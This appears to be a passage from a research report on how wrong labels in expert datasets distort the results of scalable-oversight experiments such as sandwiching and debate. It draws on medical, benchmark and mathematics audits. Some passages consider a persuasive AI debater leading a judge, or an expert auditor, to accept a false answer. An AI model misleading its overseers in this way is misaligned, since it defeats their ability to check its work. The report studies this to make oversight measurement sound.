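| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Pathologists who chose something milder | Pathologists who chose something more severe | Panel members' own first diagnoses that matched |
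|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Overall, the pathologists gave the panel's diagnosis 75.3% of the time. They nearly always recognised invasive cancer but matched the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings. For one atypia slide, 13 of 27 pathologists chose atypia, 9 chose benign tissue and 5 chose DCIS.

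These are disagreement rates, but many readers took them for error rates. CLP Magazine's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reports that pathologists across the country were frustrated that the study seemed to suggest nearly 25% of diagnoses might be wrong. Elmore and colleagues write that pathology has no perfect gold standard. They also had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patient outcomes any better than the other pathologists' did. All three specialists on the panel agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

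The panel's verdicts were most debatable in 17 of the 240 cases, where the specialists initially disagreed and then settled on a diagnosis that differed from the other pathologists' most common choice. Replacing those verdicts with the most common choice, or leaving the cases out, changed the result little. But this check does not cover cases in which the specialists all agreed from the start and the other pathologists usually disagreed with them.

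The overall figure also depends on the choice of cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately made atypia 30% of their set, although it is found in only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. If the share had been 7%, with the other diagnoses kept in proportion, the pathologists would have matched the panel about 84% of the time. Oversight researchers who look for difficult questions change the mix in the same way, so they should expect more disagreement than in a field's everyday work.

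The pathologists could partly tell when their diagnosis was open to dispute. They matched the panel 82% of the time when they did not want a second opinion, and 63% when they did. Asking labelers whether they want a second opinion takes almost no effort, and researchers could use the answers to decide which labels a panel should review. This method would still miss many disputed labels, since about half of the mismatches were in cases where the pathologist did not want a second opinion.

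### Patients in intensive care

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when AI systems learn from experts who disagree. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital used the same 60 sets of intensive care readings, including heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses, to rate how ill each patient was. The scale ran from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable).

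The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another intensive-care database. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the pair that agreed least had a kappa of −0.01, which is no better than chance. A hospital that adopted one of these models would get quite different ratings depending on which consultant's labels the model was trained on.

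Kappa here measures disagreement between models, so it does not show how often any consultant was wrong. It may also exaggerate the differences between the consultants, because a few unusual ratings can change a model's behaviour considerably when it has only 60 examples to learn from.

The database recorded what happened to the patients, which gave the researchers a standard other than expert opinion. They counted A as the correct rating for the half of patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and E as correct for the half who died there. Judging by the models' performance, they concluded there may be no "super expert" whose labels everyone else should adopt. Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants also consistently produced models that performed worse than the best available.

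In most cases, the best results came from dropping the consultants whose ratings a model could not learn to reproduce, then combining the remaining ratings. This makes sense if those consultants were inconsistent. But a consultant who weighs the readings subtly would also be hard to imitate from 60 examples, and dropping that person would remove useful knowledge.

These outcomes are an imperfect check on the labels. The consultants rated how ill a patient was, not whether the patient would die within the hour. Many patients who arrive extremely ill recover, so a rating of E could be correct for a patient who recovered.

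### Physicians judging a chatbot's answers

Physicians also often disagree when they assess written medical advice, a task closer to what they would do in a sandwiching experiment. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, physicians decide whether a model's reply meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* covers 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%.

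Raw agreement overstates how consistently the physicians judged the replies, because they accepted 77% of them. Two physicians who each accepted 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. If every case had two physicians, 77.5% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.36.

If every criterion had one right answer in every case, a 22.5% disagreement rate between two physicians would mean that they were wrong at least 11% of the time on average. But many of the criteria call for a value judgement about what a good reply should do, so some of the disagreements may come from questions with more than one defensible answer.

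Researchers can't remove much of this disagreement by finding the bad graders. Differences in how strict or lenient the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also didn't clearly agree more within their own specialty, although the analysis relied on guesses about each physician's specialty and might have missed an effect.

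It is also hard to predict which cases will divide physicians. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion scored an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Other researchers reached 0.78 when predicting disagreement over photographs of diabetic eye disease. Researchers studying open-ended advice may have to collect several opinions on every question to find out where physicians disagree.

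### Rechecking labels with language models

Language models are a cheaper way to look for errors in existing datasets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used four models to recheck datasets that label texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source. In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original label marked the text "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent.

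The researchers took 160 examples from each of four datasets and combined the models' answers. Two of them, acting as the experts, then independently reviewed every example on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing the label or the models' answer. They then discussed the examples on which they differed. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) had similarly used people to recheck suspicious labels.

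| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong | Share of these disputes in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The two middle columns show that treating every disagreement as a label error would have overstated the error rate by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.6. The models' confidence helps to identify which disputed labels are wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

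The experts' figures estimate how often labels are wrong, but they depend on two people's judgement and are uncertain because they cover only 160 examples per dataset. Nahum and colleagues calculate that at least 3.0% of labels in the full paraphrase dataset and at least 15.8% in the full dialogue dataset are wrong. The experts did not review labels that the models accepted, so mistakes the models shared with the original labelers are not counted.

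### Humanity's Last Exam

Judging whether a sentence matches its source takes careful reading but little specialist knowledge. Errors are harder to find in questions that only a few specialists can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 such questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

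Reviewers with graduate degrees checked the questions before release, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so for many questions the writer was probably the only person who had worked through the whole answer. Writers also had a reason to submit questions that looked hard. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

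In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, reviewed its biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a figure of about 18%. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public benchmark, based on an audit of 300 questions that appear to have been chosen at random. If they were, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

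Phan and colleagues report "expert disagreement" rates from a process in which several reviewers looked at each question and its writer could answer their objections. When the researchers instead counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, the rate for the health-related questions rose from 18% to 25%. The questions and answers were the same, so the flagging rule accounts for the whole increase and for more than half of the gap between the 18% and FutureHouse's 30%.

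Either rule can produce wrong labels. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each mistakenly objects to 5% of sound questions. If one objection is enough to flag a question, they will flag about 14% of the sound ones. There is good reason to worry about mistaken objections, because Phan and colleagues describe several cases in which one reviewer knew of a crucial fact or a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others could not verify.

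Letting writers defend their questions reduces such false alarms, but it may let mistakes through, because a writer usually knows more about the topic than the reviewers and has an interest in keeping the question. Some questions draw on the writer's own laboratory experience, which others can't check in the literature. Others ask for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer may reject an answer as untrue when the writer only meant that it was the best one listed.

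### What HLE-Verified found

In a much larger review, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, several AI models tried to solve it eight times, and the company's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain.

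A question could be among the 73% without having a wrong answer, because it passed only if the reviewers found positive evidence that both its wording and its answer were right. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. Many of the uncertain questions came from subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often could not decide whether the answer was correct.

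The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions affected scoring. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the questions without images and reported detailed scores for seven. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points across all the questions without images. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

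Even the 26% figure only approximates the error rate, because some of the changes repaired symbols or notation and the uncertain questions may contain further mistakes. The higher scores are also weaker evidence for the revisions than they appear, because AI models helped find the errors and propose corrections. If the models made the same mistake and the experts accepted it, the revised label would be wrong but the scores would still go up.

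Many of the errors were nevertheless clear. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the original answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brain. The revised answer placed it in the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

Another revision depends on how the question is interpreted. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips can round the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is what the theory predicts. An engineer who had seen the rounding problem could reasonably defend the original answer, so the right answer depends on the question's exact wording.

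### FrontierMath

Errors can go unnoticed for a long time even in mathematics, where experts can settle a dispute with a proof. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed for the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random subsample of FrontierMath problems a second time, and they found errors in about one in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 7% for the original release. At that point, the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

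In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers had not yet confirmed the errors, but Epoch AI believed most were real. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

If the early subsample was typical, its reviewers caught only about one in eight of the faulty problems. They likely missed the rest because checking a problem thoroughly takes so much work. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads through a solution and finds each step plausible has done less work than someone who solves the problem from scratch.

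The errors were about as common in the main set (128 of 300 problems needed attention) as in the hardest tier (19 of 50). But Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and less than 2% of the others, which suggests that errors in the hardest problems were more difficult to fix.

The 42% is closer to an error rate than most of the figures for medicine, because it counts problems that the group changed or withdrew after a full review. It does not generalize to every expert dataset, since few contain questions that take hours to check. But it does show that a low error estimate from a quick second review is weak evidence that a difficult dataset has few errors.

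### Why difficult questions collect errors

Hard benchmarks also contain many faulty questions because researchers choose questions that models fail. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its label is wrong, so this selection keeps most of the faulty questions and discards many of the sound ones.

Let ε be the label error rate before selection, b the share of faulty questions that models fail, and s the share of sound questions that they fail. The faulty share among the failures is

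εb / (εb + (1 − ε)s)

Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions are faulty and a model fails 45 of those 50. If it also fails 30% of the 950 sound questions, it has 285 genuine failures, and faulty questions account for about 14% of all its failures. A better model that also fails 45 faulty questions but only 5% of the sound ones has about 48 genuine failures, so faulty questions account for nearly half of its total.

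| Share of sound questions that the model fails | Faulty share of all its failures |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

Every row uses the same dataset. As models improve, the questions they still fail become less representative of difficult questions. Using hurried readers to select the hard half of QuALITY had a similar effect, as did OpenAI's choice to audit the SWE-bench problems that its model had trouble with.

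The assumption that models fail about 90% of faulty questions is realistic. Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of some questions. The seven models had failed 80% to 92% of the original versions but failed only 48% to 57% of the revised ones, so most of these questions were not unusually hard once repaired.

Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions this way before experts reviewed them. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models, and generally only questions the models failed could go forward. Phan and colleagues recorded over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed the question in about 13,000 of them. If 5% of the attempts involved a faulty question and the models failed 90% of those, about 3,150 of the 13,000 were faulty, or 24%. The true starting rate is unknown, and contributors could revise a question and try again. But the example shows that an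 ordinary rate of mistakes, followed by this selection and a five-minute review, could produce the error rates reported for this benchmark even if contributors were not careless.

Oversight researchers can cause the same problem if they test the judge first and keep only the questions that the judge fails. They can reduce it by choosing questions for a reason that does not depend on the label, such as the judge's lack of access to a text or lack of training in a subject.

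### How to measure the rate for a particular dataset

Error rates vary so much that researchers can't safely apply one dataset's figure to another. They need to audit their own dataset, starting with a random sample of all its questions. A sample of disputed questions or of models' failures will overstate the error rate, for the reasons above. With 200 randomly chosen questions and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

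Before the audit, the researchers should decide what counts as a fault. Possible faults include wrong answers, ambiguous questions and missing information, and reporting them separately helps. A spelling mistake in the explanation should not count if it leaves the question and answer intact.

The auditors should then solve each question without seeing the label, with enough time to do it. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, paying two experts to spend an hour each on every one of 200 questions would cost about $40,000, which is expensive but much less than building a new dataset of that kind.

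Even careful auditors miss errors and raise false alarms. To find out how often, researchers can mix in some questions with errors they have planted and others whose answers they have proved. Let F be the share of the sample that the auditors flag, h the share of planted errors that they catch, and a the share of proven questions that they wrongly flag. If the auditors perform equally well on the real questions, the label error rate is

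ε = (F − a) / (h − a)

For example, if auditors flag 12% of the sample, catch 60% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 4% of the proven questions, the estimated error rate is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04), or about 14%. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, because the question's writer and perhaps a reviewer have already missed the natural ones. If so, the true rate is higher than the formula suggests.

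Some questions will remain undecided, and researchers should report them rather than force a verdict. If auditors find 20 faulty questions in a sample of 200 and can't settle another 30, the faulty share of the sample is between 10% and 25%. A large number of undecided questions can add more uncertainty than sampling error does.

An audit of this kind works well for mathematics and much of science, where auditors can usually show each other who is right. But another group of pathologists reviewing a borderline biopsy would only add more opinions. To learn whose diagnoses of atypia were better, researchers would have to follow the patients and see which diagnoses best predicted later cancer, while accounting for the treatment each diagnosis led to.

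## How label error changes a measured difference

If wrong labels lower the scores of two oversight methods by the same number of points, the better method still scores higher. People who accept a filtered dataset with a few faulty questions are assuming something like this. Their critics worry that the errors could favour one method and reverse the result. Either can happen, depending on how the judges answer the faulty questions.

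Let ε be the label error rate, a the judge's accuracy on sound questions, and q the share of faulty questions on which the judge picks the marked answer. The judge's measured accuracy is

m = (1 − ε)a + εq

Suppose 40 of 500 questions are faulty, so ε is 8%. A judge who is right on 75% of the 460 sound questions (a = 75%) scores 345 points on them. Picking the marked answer on half of the faulty questions (q = 50%) adds 20 points, for a measured accuracy of 73%. This score is too low because the judge matched the faulty labels less often than the sound ones. If q were higher than a, the score would be too high.

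### Errors unrelated to the judge

In the simplest case, every question has two options, every faulty question has the wrong one marked, and the judge finds the true answer as often on these questions as on the others. The judge then picks the marked answer on a faulty question only by making a mistake, so q = 1 − a, and

m = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2ε points to the score, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, methods with true accuracies of 70% and 80% score 66% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better method still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

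Smaller differences take more questions to detect. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, or by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Label error rate | How large a true 10-point gain appears | Questions needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6 points | 1.09 times |
| 5% | 9.0 points | 1.23 times |
| 10% | 8.0 points | 1.56 times |
| 20% | 6.0 points | 2.78 times |

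The number of questions needed is somewhat higher than this, because scores closer to 50% also vary more by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 questions per method if all the labels were correct and about 510 if 10% were wrong.

The shrinkage depends on the kind of question. With four options, a mistaken judge picks the option wrongly marked correct only about a third of the time, so a 10-point gain appears as 8.7 points when ε is 10%. If the faulty questions have no right answer and both judges pick the marked option half the time, the same gain appears as 9 points.

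Label errors can distort a measured difference more if they cluster in one subject. Zhai and colleagues reviewed questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had failed a first check. They rated the answer valid for about 65% of those in computer science but under 30% of those in physics, where most of the rest were uncertain. Suppose half of a dataset is physics with 30% of its labels wrong, and half is mathematics with 5% wrong. A new method raises accuracy by 12 points in physics and lowers it by 8 in mathematics, so it truly gains 2 points on average. If each question has two options and neither judge is drawn to the wrong labels, the measured changes are +4.8 and −7.2, so the method appears to lose 1.2 points on average.

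### Errors that favour one method

The judges may also differ in how often they match faulty labels. If Δ stands for the difference between a new method and an old one, the true difference on sound questions is

Δa = (Δm − εΔq) / (1 − ε)

Researchers who know nothing about q can only say that Δq lies between −1 and 1. The true difference then lies between (Δm − ε)/(1 − ε) and (Δm + ε)/(1 − ε).

Suppose the new method scores 370 out of 500 and the old one 345, a gain of 5 percentage points, and 40 of the labels are faulty. If the new method's judge matched all 40 faulty labels and the old method's judge matched none, then the new method's judge was right on 330 of the 460 questions with sound labels and the old method's judge on 345. The new method is then 3.3 points worse. If instead the old method's judge matched all 40 and the new method's judge matched none, the new method is 14.1 points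 better. The experiment therefore cannot show which method is better or by how much.

These extremes are unlikely, but smaller differences in q still matter. The table gives the true gain behind a measured gain of 5 points.

| Label error rate | Judges match faulty labels equally often | New method matches 25 points more | New method matches 50 points more | New method matches all, old one none |
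|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 8% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | −3.3 |
| 12% | 5.7 | 2.3 | −1.1 | −8.0 |

If the new method's measured gain is larger than the label error rate, the method must be better on the correctly labeled questions. Researchers can quickly check this before paying for relabeling.

Imitating experts would raise q. A model trained to predict physicians' answers will learn their outdated rules along with their sound ones, and it will score well wherever the label follows an outdated rule. A method that has the model reason from recent trial results could lose points on the same questions for correct answers.

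A shared misconception can have a similar effect. A debater who learned from the same textbooks as the question's writer can defend the writer's mistake fluently and quote sources for it. This may persuade a judge who, working alone, might have guessed and matched the wrong label only half the time.

Some methods may also give judges more practice at working out what the question's writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues saw their debates turn into attempts to do this. The skill raises scores on badly worded questions without making anyone better at finding the truth.

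The scores that Zhai and colleagues collected show how much q can vary between AI models that answer alone. On questions whose wording or answer the researchers later revised, Claude Opus 4.6 had matched the original answer 20.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 14.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 7.9%. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on these questions and Claude 50.2%, though a gap that small could be chance. Across all the questions without images, Claude's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5, so the faulty questions had exaggerated its lead but not reversed the ranking.

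Deleting those questions would have had a different effect from repairing them. If they made up about 26% of the total, as the models' scores suggest, Claude's lead on the remaining questions was also about 5.6 points. Researchers who drop faulty questions should say so, because their result covers only the questions that were already sound.

### What medicine has learned about imperfect references

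Medical researchers have long studied this problem because they often score new tests against an imperfect reference standard. When a disease is rare, a few wrong labels can make an accurate test look much worse than it is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the reference standard correctly labels all 40 but also labels 20 healthy patients as sick. A perfect new test would agree with only 40 of the 60 positive labels, so it would appear to miss a third of the sick patients, even though only 2% of the labels are wrong.

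*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a similar hypothetical case in which a test that detects 98% of sick patients appears to detect 67.1%. An oversight experiment could have the same problem if only a few of the solutions are flawed and researchers report the share of those that a judge catches.

The bias is usually downward, but Hawkins and colleagues show that it can also be upward, depending on which patients the reference standard gets wrong. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* considers cases where both the test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable readings. In these cases, researchers who don't correct for the unreliability underestimate the test's accuracy by an amount that depends on kappa and on how common the disease is.

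Shared errors have the opposite effect, because they make a method look more accurate than it is. Gutierrez and Papa, who compared a measure of breathing effort with an observer's rating of breathlessness, warn that deep sedation could affect both. A heavily sedated patient might be breathless without looking distressed or breathing hard, so both methods would miss the breathlessness and their agreement would count as a success.

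Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn that an imperfect reference can also bias a comparison between two tests, whether researchers subtract one test's accuracy from the other's or take a ratio. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* reports that in trials of paired screening tests, misclassifying sick people as healthy makes both tests look better than they are. If this effect is greater for one test, the observed difference can be larger or smaller than the true one.

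Correlated errors are probably a greater danger in oversight experiments than in medicine, because a medical test neither tries to persuade anyone nor learns from the experts who set the reference standard.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements inflates accuracy

An obvious remedy is to recheck the cases where the test and the reference disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. In the 1990s, they used it to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia, which could detect infections that the older method of growing the bacteria in culture had missed. If the new test was positive and the culture negative, they ran another test. If that was positive too, they counted the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

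In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected that the recalculated figures are too high, even if the extra test is perfect. A worked example from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, shows why in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients. A perfect third test, applied to the other nine, agrees with the new test on eight.

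| | Scored against the older test | After rechecking the nine disagreements | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on whom the new test counts as right | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sick patients it appears to detect | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

Rechecking made both figures less accurate. Both tests had been wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those patients. As with Gutierrez and Papa's method for settling disputed labels, rechecking only the disagreements can never lower the new test's score. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would raise the score. Using one to settle each of the nine disagreements would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

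Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that scoring against culture alone is biased too. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared the two approaches under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. Discrepant analysis had a small bias in estimating specificity (the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears), generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. The accuracy of its sensitivity estimates (the share of infected people whom a test detects) depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives. Hawkins and colleagues likewise conclude that neither approach is always closer to the truth.

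This is a fair defence of discrepant analysis against the uncorrected figures. But researchers usually don't know the reference standard's error rates, which they would need to tell which figure is better. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended.

Some studies still use versions of the practice. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* describes a trial in which researchers built a stronger reference standard from antibody tests, repeat PCR tests, and hospital and death records, but only for patients whose results conflicted. They also made a separate statistical adjustment. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, the researchers investigated disagreements and reported what they found, but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.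 The second approach is a better model for oversight experiments because readers learn why the results conflicted without seeing an inflated score.

### Audits that recheck only failures

An audit that reviews only the questions where the judge's answer differs from the label is a form of discrepant analysis. Suppose two methods are tested on the same 500 two-option questions, 40 of which have wrong labels. Under method A, a persuasive debater leads the judge to the answer wrongly marked correct on 30 of those 40 questions. Under method B, this happens on only 10. Under each method, the judge is right on 345 of the 460 correctly labeled questions.

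| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the original labels | 75% | 71% |
| Score after perfect auditors recheck each judge's failures | 77% | 77% |
| Score with every label corrected | 71% | 75% |

The original labels make the less accurate method look better. The recheck then makes the methods look equal, because it counts each judge as correct on all 40 mislabeled questions. With two answer options, the recheck overstates accuracy by εq, so it inflates accuracy most for the method whose judge was misled most often.

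Rechecking failures can still be useful for other purposes. Vendrow and colleagues inspected the questions that models got wrong to find out whether the remaining failures were real, which didn't require checking the successes. Zhai and colleagues reviewed every question, then had experts audit a question again if several strong models repeatedly failed it. They also did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct, which offers some protection against errors that models share.

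Researchers who only want to compare two methods need to relabel only the questions on which the two judges gave different answers. When both judges gave the same answer, correcting the label changes both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. If the judges differ on 120 of 500 questions, and two experts each spend an hour per question at GPQA's rate, relabeling costs about $24,000 instead of $100,000. However, this does not show how accurate either method is.

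### Relabeling a random sample

To measure accuracy itself, researchers also have to recheck questions where the judge agreed with the label. The FDA recommends applying the best available standard to a random subset of all cases, or to every disagreement plus a random sample of agreements.

Hawkins and colleagues show how to do this with a hypothetical set of 3,000 specimens. They sort the specimens into four groups by whether a new test and a reference test were each positive or negative, recheck 200 from each group with a perfect test, and weight each group's results by its size. The new test had appeared to detect 90% of positive specimens, but the corrected figure is 95.6%. This takes 800 rechecks, while comparing the new test directly with the perfect test would need about 1,450 specimens for the same precision. An oversight experiment comparing two methods could sort its questions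 by whether each method's judge matched the label, then recheck a sample from each of the four groups.

Researchers should hide the original labels, the judges' answers and the debate transcripts from the experts who relabel the questions. A debater who persuaded the judge of a false claim might also persuade the expert, and the audit would then confirm the judge's mistake.

Suppose researchers relabel a random 200 questions from the experiment with the 5-point gain and find that 16 of them, or 8%, are faulty. The new method's judge matched the marked answer on 10 of the 16, and the old method's judge on 6, a difference of 25 points. The best estimate of the true gain is (5 − 0.08 × 25) / 0.92, or about 3.3 points.

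But 16 questions are too few to measure q well. The 25-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 34 points, which puts the true gain between 0.3 and 6.2 points. If the label error rate is 10%, which the sample cannot rule out, the range is −0.9 to 6.5 points and includes zero. Chance variation in the measured gain would widen the range further.

Some medical studies already publish ranges of this sort. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of an AI system that looks for strokes in brain scans, recalculates the system's accuracy under nine combinations of assumed error rates for the radiologists' verdicts. It also draws error rates at random 50,000 times and reports how often they are impossible given the data. *Rapid point-of-care quantification of high-sensitivity C-reactive protein in pulpal blood*, a small study of a blood marker for inflamed teeth, reports a median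 of 56% for the corrected share of cases detected, with the middle half of the simulated results between 42% and 69%. The BrainScan analysis assumes that the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the software's, so its range could exclude the true accuracy if both overlook the same strokes. An oversight experiment should vary q as well as ε.

Researchers need to relabel more questions to reduce this uncertainty, because running more debates on the same questions would leave the same labels wrong. They can find wrong labels faster by sampling more heavily from questions where a judge rejected the label, provided that they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling and still check some questions where the judge accepted it.

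## How label error affects sandwiching results

The result of a sandwiching experiment depends on the experts' score as well as the non-experts', so an error in either can distort it.

### The first sandwiching experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could answer hard questions better by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model. Some questions came from MMLU and often required specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per story, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

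Five people worked on each dataset. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after each question, which departs from the sandwiching design. Seeing the answers probably taught them little, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well without the model's help. One scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, where the rest averaged 49%. Both had beaten the model, so they were not the weaker supervisors the design requires. But excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

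| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Non-experts alone, combined by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Non-experts with the model, combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Non-experts using the model did better than either did alone, but they could be confidently wrong. When their combined vote on MMLU, which gave more weight to confident answers, reached the highest level of confidence, it matched the label only 81% of the time. Faulty labels may explain some of the mismatches, but participants also accepted false claims that the model made sound plausible.

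The expert estimate for QuALITY comes from people who read the stories without a time limit. The MMLU estimate was only the dataset creators' hypothesis about how well a committee of experts would do.

### The gap recovered

The gap recovered is the share of the accuracy gap between unaided non-experts and experts that an oversight method closes:

gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

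The gap recovered is how much of the difference between non-experts' and experts' scores a method closes. A method that does not help scores 0%, and one that brings non-experts up to the experts' level scores 100%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defined this measure for experiments with AI models, but it suits sandwiching too. On MMLU, the gap recovered is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or about 55%. On QuALITY, it is about 63%.

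Both expert estimates are for groups, so it may be fairer to compare them with the combined votes. The share of the gap recovered is then 50% on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY.

### When label errors cancel out

Label errors unrelated to the answers don't change the share of the gap recovered if researchers score all three groups on the same labels. Suppose non-experts answer 60% of four-option questions correctly on their own and 78% with help, while experts answer 96% correctly. The method recovers half of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts. Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, each group finds the true answer as often on those questions as on the others, and mistakes fall evenly among the wrong options. The measured scores are then 55.3%, 70.9% and 86.5%. The gain from help and the full gap both shrink by about 13%, so the method still recovers 50% of the gap.

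The errors no longer cancel if the experts' score comes from a different source. If researchers compared the measured scores of 55.3% and 70.9% with the experts' true accuracy of 96%, they would calculate that only 38% of the gap was recovered.

Label errors could make the MMLU result too low. If a committee of experts is right on 90% of the questions but 6% of the labels are wrong, the committee would score only about 85%. With that ceiling, participants would have recovered about 65% of the gap instead of 55%. The hypothesized 90% could also be too low, and a ceiling of 95% would lower the result to 48%. The excluded participant's unaided score of 84% is weak evidence against a ceiling as low as 85%, since a committee of experts should comfortably beat one person who is good at trivia.

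Even with a measured ceiling, label errors would not have cancelled exactly, because participants answered different questions with and without the model. If 8% of MMLU's labels were faulty, two random samples of 100 questions could easily differ by four faulty labels. If participants matched faulty labels 50 percentage points less often than sound ones, that difference would change the measured gain by about two percentage points. Using the same questions in both conditions, with different people in each, would avoid this problem.

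The share of the gap recovered is least stable on questions that experts dispute, where Elangovan and colleagues found that experts score little better than people who guess. If experts score 60% and unaided non-experts 50%, the gap is 10 points, so a two-point error in the assisted score changes the share recovered by 20 percentage points.

### Gains that come from copying the model

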